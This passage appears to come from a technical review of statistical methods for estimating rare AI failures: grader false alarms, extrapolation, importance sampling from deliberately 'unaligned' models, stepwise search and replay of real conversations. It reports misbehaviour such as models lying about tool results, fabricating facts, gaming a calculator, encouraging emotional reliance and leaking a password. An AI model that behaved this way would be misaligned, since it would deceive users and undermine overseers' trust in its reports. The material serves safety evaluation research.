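| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3n E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma's rate divided by GPT-OSS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful content, no explicit refusal or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

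Gemma often responded to harmful requests without explicitly refusing them, while GPT-OSS more often produced nonsense. Under the grader's instructions, even a safe and ethical answer to a harmful request counted as a missing refusal if it came without an explicit refusal. Some companies would not consider that a failure, so testers need to write down their definition of failure before comparing models, and report the count for each label as well as the total.

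To predict failures in production, Broadwater multiplies these rates by the number of requests. Under the broadest definition, 100,000 requests would produce about 19,500 failures with Gemma and 7,800 with GPT-OSS. But this holds only if the requests resemble the 90 prompts, and most customers don't ask for help with fraud. If one in 1,000 of a service's 10 million daily requests resembled those prompts, Gemma would produce about 540 harmful responses a day, or 1,950 failures under the broadest definition.

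The prediction also treats every run as independent. Broadwater calls it a first-order approximation and does not model users who adapt, changes over time or failures with a common cause. The 9,000 runs of each model cover only 90 prompts, so they may be little more useful than 90 tests for predicting behaviour on new prompts. Broadwater found that the estimates stabilised after 20 to 50 runs of each prompt.

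Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times can understate the risk. Such testing certainly misses failing prompts, but it should not lower the average failure rate, as the later experiment with 5 and 150 runs confirmed. Gemma scored 97.8% when Broadwater ran each prompt three times, on a scale that gives half marks for a missing refusal. Its labels from the 100 runs give about 88% on the same scale. Chance is very unlikely to explain a 10-point gap, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the scoring.

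Temperature can also affect the failure rate. GPT-OSS's rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8, while the other models' rates changed little. Gemma's rate in the later study was 0.63%, far below even the 5.4% under the strictest definition here. The two studies used different selections of prompts and grading rules, so neither figure is Gemma's failure rate in general.

### When most alarms are false

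A grader that is accurate enough for common failures can be almost useless for rare ones. Suppose a million outputs contain 10 failures. The grader catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable outputs. That adds about 1,000 false alarms, so about 99% of its flags are wrong. A tester who reported every flag as a failure would overstate the failure rate about a hundredfold.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the problem at Pinterest, which uses a model to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. They write the measured rate as:

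measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true rate, r is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. When failures are rare, θ is close to zero and f dominates. Solving for the true rate gives a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction works well when failures are common. In the example with 10 failures, it needs a very precise value of f, because an error of 0.01 percentage points would change the result by 100 failures. To know f to within 10 per million, the tester would need about 38 million acceptable outputs with reliable labels, far more than the million in the test. A weak grader makes the correction even less precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the variance grows as 1/J², where J is r − f. If J is 0.2, the variance is 25 times what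 it would be with a perfect grader.

Having people read the flagged outputs is more practical. At one minute each, 1,010 flags take about 17 hours, while a million outputs would take nearly 17,000. Reviewers also make mistakes, and one who wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms adds 10 wrongly confirmed failures to the 10 real ones. If three reviewers make mistakes independently at that rate, a majority vote reduces the expected number of wrongly confirmed failures to 0.3. Pinterest checks its grader against a majority vote of three people before using it for a new policy. When the measured rate jumps, Pinterest reruns the grader on the same items and sends those that most influence the estimate to experts.

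Adding another grader can reduce the reading. If it had the same 0.1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were independent of the first grader's, only about one of the 1,000 false alarms would remain. But that independence is unlikely. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. Two graders may likewise misread the same sarcastic answer or quotation. If the second grader repeated half of the first one's mistakes, 500 false alarms would remain.

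A second grader that detects 80% of real failures would also discard two of the 10, so it is safer to use its verdicts to decide what people read first.

Reading the flags can't reveal failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model grader for agents that handle customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. On one dataset it flagged nothing, and a failure rate can't be calculated from that result. If a grader catches one failure in five, 1,000 tests without a flag give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.5% instead of 0.3%, which is up to 150,000 failures a day at 10 million requests.

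Testers can measure this weakness by mixing known failures into the outputs. If the grader catches all 300 planted examples, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1% for failures of that kind. The grader may still miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

The grader's measured accuracy also depends on which outputs the tester checks. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their grader with a human reader on 200 responses and found that the two agreed on 80%. Their figures imply that the grader wrongly flagged 17 of 104 acceptable responses, or 16%. Its false-alarm rate on the full set of outputs must have been far lower, since it flagged only 0.63% of Gemma's responses. To estimate the false-alarm rate in production, the tester needs a random sample of ordinary outputs.

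### Limits that engineers found earlier

Engineers reached similar conclusions about aircraft software more than thirty years ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

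Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. In general, the chance of a further s hours without a failure is t / (t + s). The same reasoning applies to requests. After 1,000 tests without a failure, an assistant has a 50% chance of handling the next 1,000 requests without one. A service with 10 million requests a day receives that many in about nine seconds, and the assistant's chance of a whole day without a failure is about one in 10,000.

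*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

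Estimating a failure rate takes much more testing than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough to expect about 96 deaths, to estimate their death rate to within 20%. An assistant that fails once in a million requests would need about 96 million tests for the same precision.

These arguments ignore everything except the test results. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that any car developer would take many precautions that give some confidence in the car before it drives. Littlewood and Strigini accept such evidence in principle, but their calculations show that 1,000 hours of testing add very little support to a claim of a million hours between failures, so almost all the confidence has to come from the earlier evidence. For AI systems, safety training is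 evidence of this kind, but a developer would need to show how often models with similar training had failed in use.

The arithmetic is the same for AI assistants, but the practical limits differ. Chat tests are fast, run in parallel and put nobody on the road at risk. At the prices in Broadwater's study, 3 million runs of a small model with a cheap grader would cost about $250. The same number of agent runs at $1 each would cost $3 million. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and that engineers can test much faster, but a busy chat service receives inputs quickly. To show that it fails less than once a day on average, engineers would need to run three days' worth of its traffic as tests without a failure.

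Test results are harder to judge for generative AI than for cars. A fatal crash is hard to miss, while a harmful answer looks like any other text until a person or a grader recognises it. Revisiting their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test software and the method for judging whether outputs are correct had become more important. They also denied having set a fixed limit for all systems, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

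A company may be able to rule out a failure rate above one in a million for an assistant if it has enough realistic prompts and enough people to review flagged responses. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion would take 3 billion tests without a failure, which equals 300 days of traffic at 10 million requests a day. A company that can't run that many tests has to extrapolate from the results it has, or release the system to a small share of users and watch for failures.

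## Estimating failures too rare to observe in testing

If a model fails on one prompt once in 500 runs and on another once in a billion, a single run of each will probably look fine. Testers can use such differences in risk to estimate failure rates with far fewer runs than the rule of three requires. In extrapolation, they measure the risk on a modest number of prompts and extend the trend to the riskier prompts that a busy service will eventually receive. In importance sampling, they draw answers from a version of the model that fails more often, then correct for the difference. In stepwise search, they move through a series of increasingly bad outcomes and multiply the probabilities of the steps.

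| Method | What the tester needs | How the estimate usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The probability of failure on each of at least 100 prompts | The worst prompts in production are of a kind missing from the test |
| Importance sampling | The model's token probabilities and a similar model that fails often | The less safe model rarely fails in the way the real one does |
| Stepwise search | A score for how bad each output is | The failure has no milder forms for the search to follow |

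### The risk on a single prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a specified behaviour. The direct way to measure this is to sample many answers to the same prompt and calculate the share that show the behaviour.

Many prompts that appear to produce only safe answers have some chance of producing a harmful one. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around the models' safety training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. Some of this increase may come from errors by the grader, which was another model. A grader that wrongly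 flags one safe answer in 10,000 would count 63% of requests as failures even if every answer were safe.

A few prompts that are unusually likely to elicit a failure often account for most of the risk in production, so Jones and colleagues focus on forecasting the highest elicitation probabilities.

### Extending the trend from the worst prompts

Suppose a tester measures the elicitation probability of 1,000 prompts and ranks them. About one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest value, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. A service that handles 100,000 requests will probably also receive a prompt with a value that only one in 100,000 reaches, and the tester has to forecast that value.

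A straight line through the probabilities themselves would eventually pass 1, which is impossible. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability p to an elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives a reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of prompts that score above ψ, falls along a nearly straight line:

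log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. To find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert the result back to a probability:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

This is called the Gumbel-tail method. In a simplified example with two points instead of ten, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. The score rises by 0.29 between these points, so extending the line adds another 0.29 each time the prompts become ten times rarer.

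| Share of prompts | Score | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.02 | Forecast |

The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore produce the behaviour in about 1 in 50 answers, although none of the 1,000 tested prompts produced it in more than about 1 in 1,000.

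To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 topics, all asking for dangerous technical information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and for the versions of both from before safety training. To avoid sampling millions of answers, they calculated the probability that the model would respond to each prompt with one fixed harmful text.

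Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 34% of them were too low. For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses all the scores, so ordinary prompts largely determine the forecast for extreme ones. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. It also had larger average errors on all three quantities they forecast:

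| Quantity | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But many of the true probabilities were so small that even a huge relative error made no practical difference.

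The probability of one fixed text is also a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords that indicated harmful information. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed 0.5 75% of the time. But 100 answers are usually too few to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from zero, and the score for zero is undefined. When fewer than ten prompts had produced any failure, they had to sample 500 answers to each.

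Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and always drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source. They did not test what happens when users change their prompts in response to the model.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling can measure elicitation probabilities that are too small to find by ordinary sampling. Let P(y) be the probability that the real model gives answer y to a prompt, and let Q(y) be the same probability for a less safe model. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The elicitation probability is the sum of P(y) over all harmful answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) doesn't change the sum:

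p = Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the less safe model, in which each harmful answer counts as its importance weight, P(y)/Q(y). The tester samples N answers from the less safe model, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by N. This estimate is correct on average if the less safe model can produce every harmful answer that the real one can.

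Suppose the real model gives a particular harmful answer once in 100,000 runs, and the less safe model gives it once in ten. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001. Out of 1,000 samples, about 100 will be harmful, and their weights add up to 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.00001. With 1,000 samples from the real model, the tester would have only a 1% chance of seeing any failures.

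Angell and colleagues make the less safe model by steering. They average a model's internal activations over safe examples and over unsafe ones, and add the difference between the two averages to the activations as the model writes. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also makes the two models less alike, so the weights vary more. The weight of an answer is the product of P/Q over all its tokens, so small differences build up. If the real model's probability were 5% higher than the less safe model's at each of 200 tokens, the weight would be about 17,000.

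Angell and colleagues limit this by mixing the two models' probabilities. They can also switch back to the real model after the first few tokens. Tokens generated after the switch have a ratio of exactly 1, so they don't affect the weight. The researchers tune the steering, mixing and switching on a tenth of the prompts.

The method produced estimates that matched those from ordinary sampling, using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating how often models respond with flattery or made-up facts to ordinary but leading questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest. It requires access to the model's weights, so a customer of a commercial service can't use it. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't write out their reasoning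 first.

A less safe model can also fail often but in the wrong way. Suppose the real model has two kinds of harmful answer:

| | Real model | Less safe model | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.00002 |
| Answer B | 9 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 | 0.9 |

The true failure rate is one in 10,000. A tester who draws 500 samples from the less safe model will get about 250 copies of answer A and, 95% of the time, no copy of answer B. The estimate will then be about one in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. The other 5% of the time, the sample will usually contain one copy of answer B, which will make the estimate about 18 times too high. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a tester normally has only one estimate. That estimate will probably look precise, because all the harmful answers in the sample have the same weight.

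Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for this problem:

variance = (p² / N) × [(1 − r) / r + D / r]

Here r is the less safe model's failure rate, and D measures how much its mix of failures differs from the real model's. Increasing r reduces the first term, but the gain disappears if D grows too much. In the example with answers A and B, r is about 0.5 and D is about 4,050, so the standard error is about 400% of the true rate. With 500 samples from the real model, it would be about 450%, so using the less safe model hardly helps. Yang and colleagues point out that testers can't rely on their samples to reveal a large D, because the answers that make D large are the ones most likely to be missing from the samples.

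Iterative Unalignment trains a copy of the model to fail more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It doesn't need any examples of the failure, but it does need a training signal that points towards it. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and delete data, for instance, the signal could be the probability of writing a delete command. The signal can include harmless cases, but it shouldn't leave out any common route to the failure.

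For events with probabilities below one in 10 million, Iterative Unalignment was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used for training. The events were appearances of particular tokens, chosen because Yang and colleagues could work out their true probabilities independently. The models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, so the figure may not apply to harmful behaviour in a large model.

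Pernice and Aranguri claim a thirtyfold saving in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). Although they also use a less safe model, their method is extrapolation and needs no importance weights. They blend the scores that the two models give each possible next token:

blended score = α × real model's score + (1 − α) × less safe model's score

They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at several values of α, then extend the trend to α = 1, which is the real model. If the blend complied 10% of the time at 0.7, 1% at 0.8 and 0.1% at 0.9, the forecast for the real model would be 0.01%. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell in a nearly straight line for Qwen 3 4B, the only model they tested, but they warn that it may not do so elsewhere.

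The thirtyfold saving applies to predicting which prompts will fail, which is easier than estimating how often they fail. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts with no failures in 100 runs and tried to predict which would fail at least once in 100,000. Their method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs. It also beat importance sampling by a wide margin, but that comparison used the less safe model without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues used. The comparison therefore doesn't show which approach is better when both are well set up.

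### Searching in steps towards worse outcomes

A one-in-10,000 event is hard to observe directly, but it may result from four steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, which uses this idea to search for prompts that cause bad responses. The method only requires sending prompts and reading the responses, so it also works with commercial models.

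Eshra and colleagues looked for extremely long responses and endless repetition, two failures that waste computing resources. They started with random prompts, using a fixed formula to turn 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens from a small open model's vocabulary. Changing the numbers slightly usually changes only some of the tokens, so the search can try prompts similar to a promising one.

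One of their tests estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, writes at least 6,000 tokens:

1. They sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 492 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to the 100 prompts behind those responses, and accepted a change only if the new response also had at least 492 tokens. This gave a new set of 1,000, and the longest tenth had at least 1,022 tokens.
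3. They repeated the process from there, and the longest tenth had at least 2,243 tokens.
4. In the last set of 1,000, about 233 responses reached 6,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 0.023%. The search took 3,700 prompts because each new set reuses 100 old ones. The same number of random prompts would have produced fewer than one such response on average.

| Model and reasoning effort | Length that counts as a failure | Estimated probability | Prompts sent |
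|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 0.023% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1.3% | 1,900 |

These figures are a poor basis for comparing the two companies' models. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the start, which probably lowered the model's rate. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text.

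Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open-weight models and found both failures in all of them. With the same source of prompts, the estimated probability of a 20,000-token response ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. In 16 of the 40 tests on these models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts caused the failure, so no further steps were needed.

The results depended heavily on the source of the prompts. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability of a 20,000-token response was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures do not estimate how common these failures are in real use. Few customers send 40 random tokens, so the figures are more useful for comparing different models on the same prompts or the same model before and after a fix.

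The researchers compared RARETRAP with ordinary sampling in four set-ups. In each, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling, but they have not checked the method on much rarer events.

Response length suits a stepwise search because a long response is partway to a very long one. Other failures have no intermediate steps for a search to follow. For example, an agent may delete a customer's data without first doing anything slightly destructive. Yang and colleagues tried a related method that changes the model's output a piece at a time, but it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

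*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses several times while the model writes, uses the model's internal activations to estimate which partial answers are most likely to end in the failure, and continues more samples from those. All the text comes from the original model, so researchers do not need to build a less safe version. The method made estimates more efficient and reliable on safety tasks with both small and large models.

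### Scoring an estimate of a rare event

Researchers can judge these methods only on events whose true probability they know, so much of the work uses artificial examples. In an early test, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. The models were tiny, and the true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could use about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

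ARC compared two approaches. Importance sampling searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then corrected the estimate for that search. Activation extrapolation used the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs to estimate how often an unusual combination of activations would produce the token. One version splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 real samples give a million artificial ones. This assumes the parts are independent. Both approaches outperformed ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation.

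Activation extrapolation doesn't require the tester to find an input that causes the failure. ARC's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can work backwards. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Real failures are harder to estimate because the tester doesn't know whether they can assume randomness or independence. ARC also points out that a simple filter could block a single unwanted token, while the failures that matter usually involve long outputs or many actions.

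Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a problem with how the same test was scored. Importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimate was exactly zero. ARC's scoring rule, the Itakura–Saito loss, gives a zero estimate an infinite penalty. ARC had avoided this penalty by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice.

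Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate e, it is:

loss = q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from q to e

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The setting α controls how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At 1.5, the penalties are about equal, and above that, underestimates cost more. For an event with a true probability of one in a million, the penalties are:

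| Scoring rule | Estimate of zero | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the logarithm (base 10) | Infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | Infinite | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Parulekar and Liu's loss, α = 1.5 | About 1,070 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The best-scoring method depended on the scoring rule. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, Parulekar and Liu's method, a stepwise search through the model's activations, was best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, ARC's activation extrapolation scored best, because it tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. The same reversal appeared with the older scoring rules, so it isn't just a product of the new one.

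A company deciding whether to release a model should usually prefer a method that tends to overestimate failure rates, since an underestimate could hide a serious danger. If the company is choosing which of 200 possible failures to fix first, a method that exaggerates the rates of the rarest ones would waste its effort. In both cases, it should treat an estimate of zero as a failed search and report how many samples the estimate was based on.

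### Failures that the inputs never trigger

The most serious objection to all three families is that they can't measure a failure that never occurs with the inputs they use. Importance sampling may give an excellent estimate for one prompt and no information about the next. RARETRAP's 40 random tokens can't show what happens in the hundredth message of a conversation. Extrapolation covers many prompts, but it assumes that the worst prompts in production continue the trend from the worst ones in the test.

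Suppose the line in the earlier example forecasts a highest elicitation probability of 0.02 among 100,000 prompts, but one prompt in 10,000 is of an unusual kind on which the model fails half the time. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test prompts include none of these, in which case the test results can't reveal the problem. The 100,000 production prompts will include about ten, so the highest probability in production will be 0.5 instead of the forecast 0.02.

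Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed how such gaps affect the Gumbel-tail method. They split its error into several parts, including noise from the choice of test prompts, which usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 score, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average closer to a 1-in-1,800 score. The lower scores are off by less, so the fitted line is too steep. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), an earlier account of this analysis, describes forecasting too high as safer than forecasting too low.

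The forecast can also be too high or too low if the true trend bends beyond the test data, depending on the direction of the bend. If the test data is missing a kind of prompt, the forecast will be too low, and this error can be much larger than the usual overestimate.

Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates with real prompts. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low at some of the deployment sizes they tried. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and this ratio showed no clear trend with model size.

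These are worst cases from very small tests. In a separate analysis with one of the models and a similar set of prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum used tests of different sizes to forecast the highest score among ten times as many prompts. For the same kind of behaviour, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. Jones and colleagues had fewer underestimates, probably partly because one model wrote all their prompts on a given topic from the same instruction, while real users' prompts are more varied.

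Rare failures are hard to estimate even when the test prompts are broadly similar to production prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by two standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. The rare prompts that produce the worst cases are too small a share of the total to affect those measures.

One proposal is to train the model so that its failures follow the forecast more closely. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But such training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. Without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password on new prompts rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

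A tester can check an extrapolation by fitting the line to 1,000 prompts and comparing the forecast with results on 10,000 others. Angell and colleagues did this kind of check, using 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were reliable. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request in the second set also had versions in the first. A stricter check would keep all versions of a request in the same set. If users fall into recognisable groups, such as different languages or long and short conversations, fitting a separate line for each group may also reveal a steeper trend that is not visible in the combined data.

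None of this reduces the number of different prompts needed to find an unusual kind of request. If a kind makes up one request in 100,000, then by the rule of three it takes about 300,000 realistic prompts to have a 95% chance of finding even one example. Fitting a line to the ten highest scores for that kind alone would take more than a million.

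## Replaying real conversations through a model before release

A company that already runs an AI service can use the messages customers sent to the previous model as realistic test prompts. In a deployment simulation, the company replays those conversations, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how often the new replies go wrong. When Williams and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT, most of their estimates were fairly close to the production rates, but one behaviour was 21 times as common as forecast.

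### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose the shop wants to move its assistant to a new model. Last month a customer asked about returning a lamp, the old model answered, and the customer then asked for a refund. The procedure has five steps:

1. The tester draws customer messages at random from recent conversations and keeps the text up to and including each one. If the draw picks the question about returning the lamp, the tester deletes the old model's answer and the refund request.
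2. The new model writes a reply, in conditions as close to production as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the tester's list.
4. The tester adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind and counts the flagged replies. If the grader flags 12 replies out of 100,000, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.
5. After the release, the tester runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

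The replies are representative because the conversations are drawn at random. A 5% failure rate on deliberately difficult prompts could correspond to almost any rate in production. If the same grader is used before and after release, a gap between the forecast and the outcome can't come from a new definition of failure. But if that grader misses half of all failures both times, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly and still be half the true rate.

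The tester stops after one reply because the customer's later messages responded to the old model and may not make sense after the new answer. A second model could play the customer, but when Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, their estimates did not improve meaningfully.

### Forecasts for three ChatGPT releases

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. These four successive models gave them three releases to forecast. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional reliance, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

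For privacy, the researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software first removed account identifiers and identifiable information. They excluded temporary chats, conversations from OpenAI employees and Enterprise plan customers, and requests from other companies' software. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with file attachments. The forecasts therefore apply only to part of ChatGPT's traffic, and a company whose customers mostly upload contracts would learn little from them.

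The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The team therefore made its final forecasts without having seen those results, but it made some of them after the release.

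Before releasing a model, a company may want to know which problems will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", an evaluation made of real messages on which earlier models had misbehaved. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 categories, so there were 27 cases across the three releases. In 13 of them, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 cases, while Challenging Prompts did so in 7. For example, help with violent wrongdoing in production fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Replay had predicted a fall, but the failure rate on Challenging Prompts had risen from 1.8% to 4.1%.

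Replay's lead is less secure than it appears from these totals. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the evaluation could not show a change in either direction. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

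A tester also can't know before a release which rates will change a lot, so it is more useful to ask how often replay is right when it forecasts a large change. The published rates include 12 such forecasts, and replay got the direction right in 10 of them.

### No overall advantage over assuming no change

Forecasting the exact rate is harder than forecasting the direction. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast over the three releases was off by a factor of 1.5. A simpler method is to skip the replay and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with that assumption, in cases per 100,000 replies.

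| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay's forecast was closer than the no-change forecast in the first three rows and further off in the last three. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. If chance alone had decided which forecast was better in each category, replay would have done at least this well 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

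The score was a standard penalty for forecasts of yes-or-no events:

penalty = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

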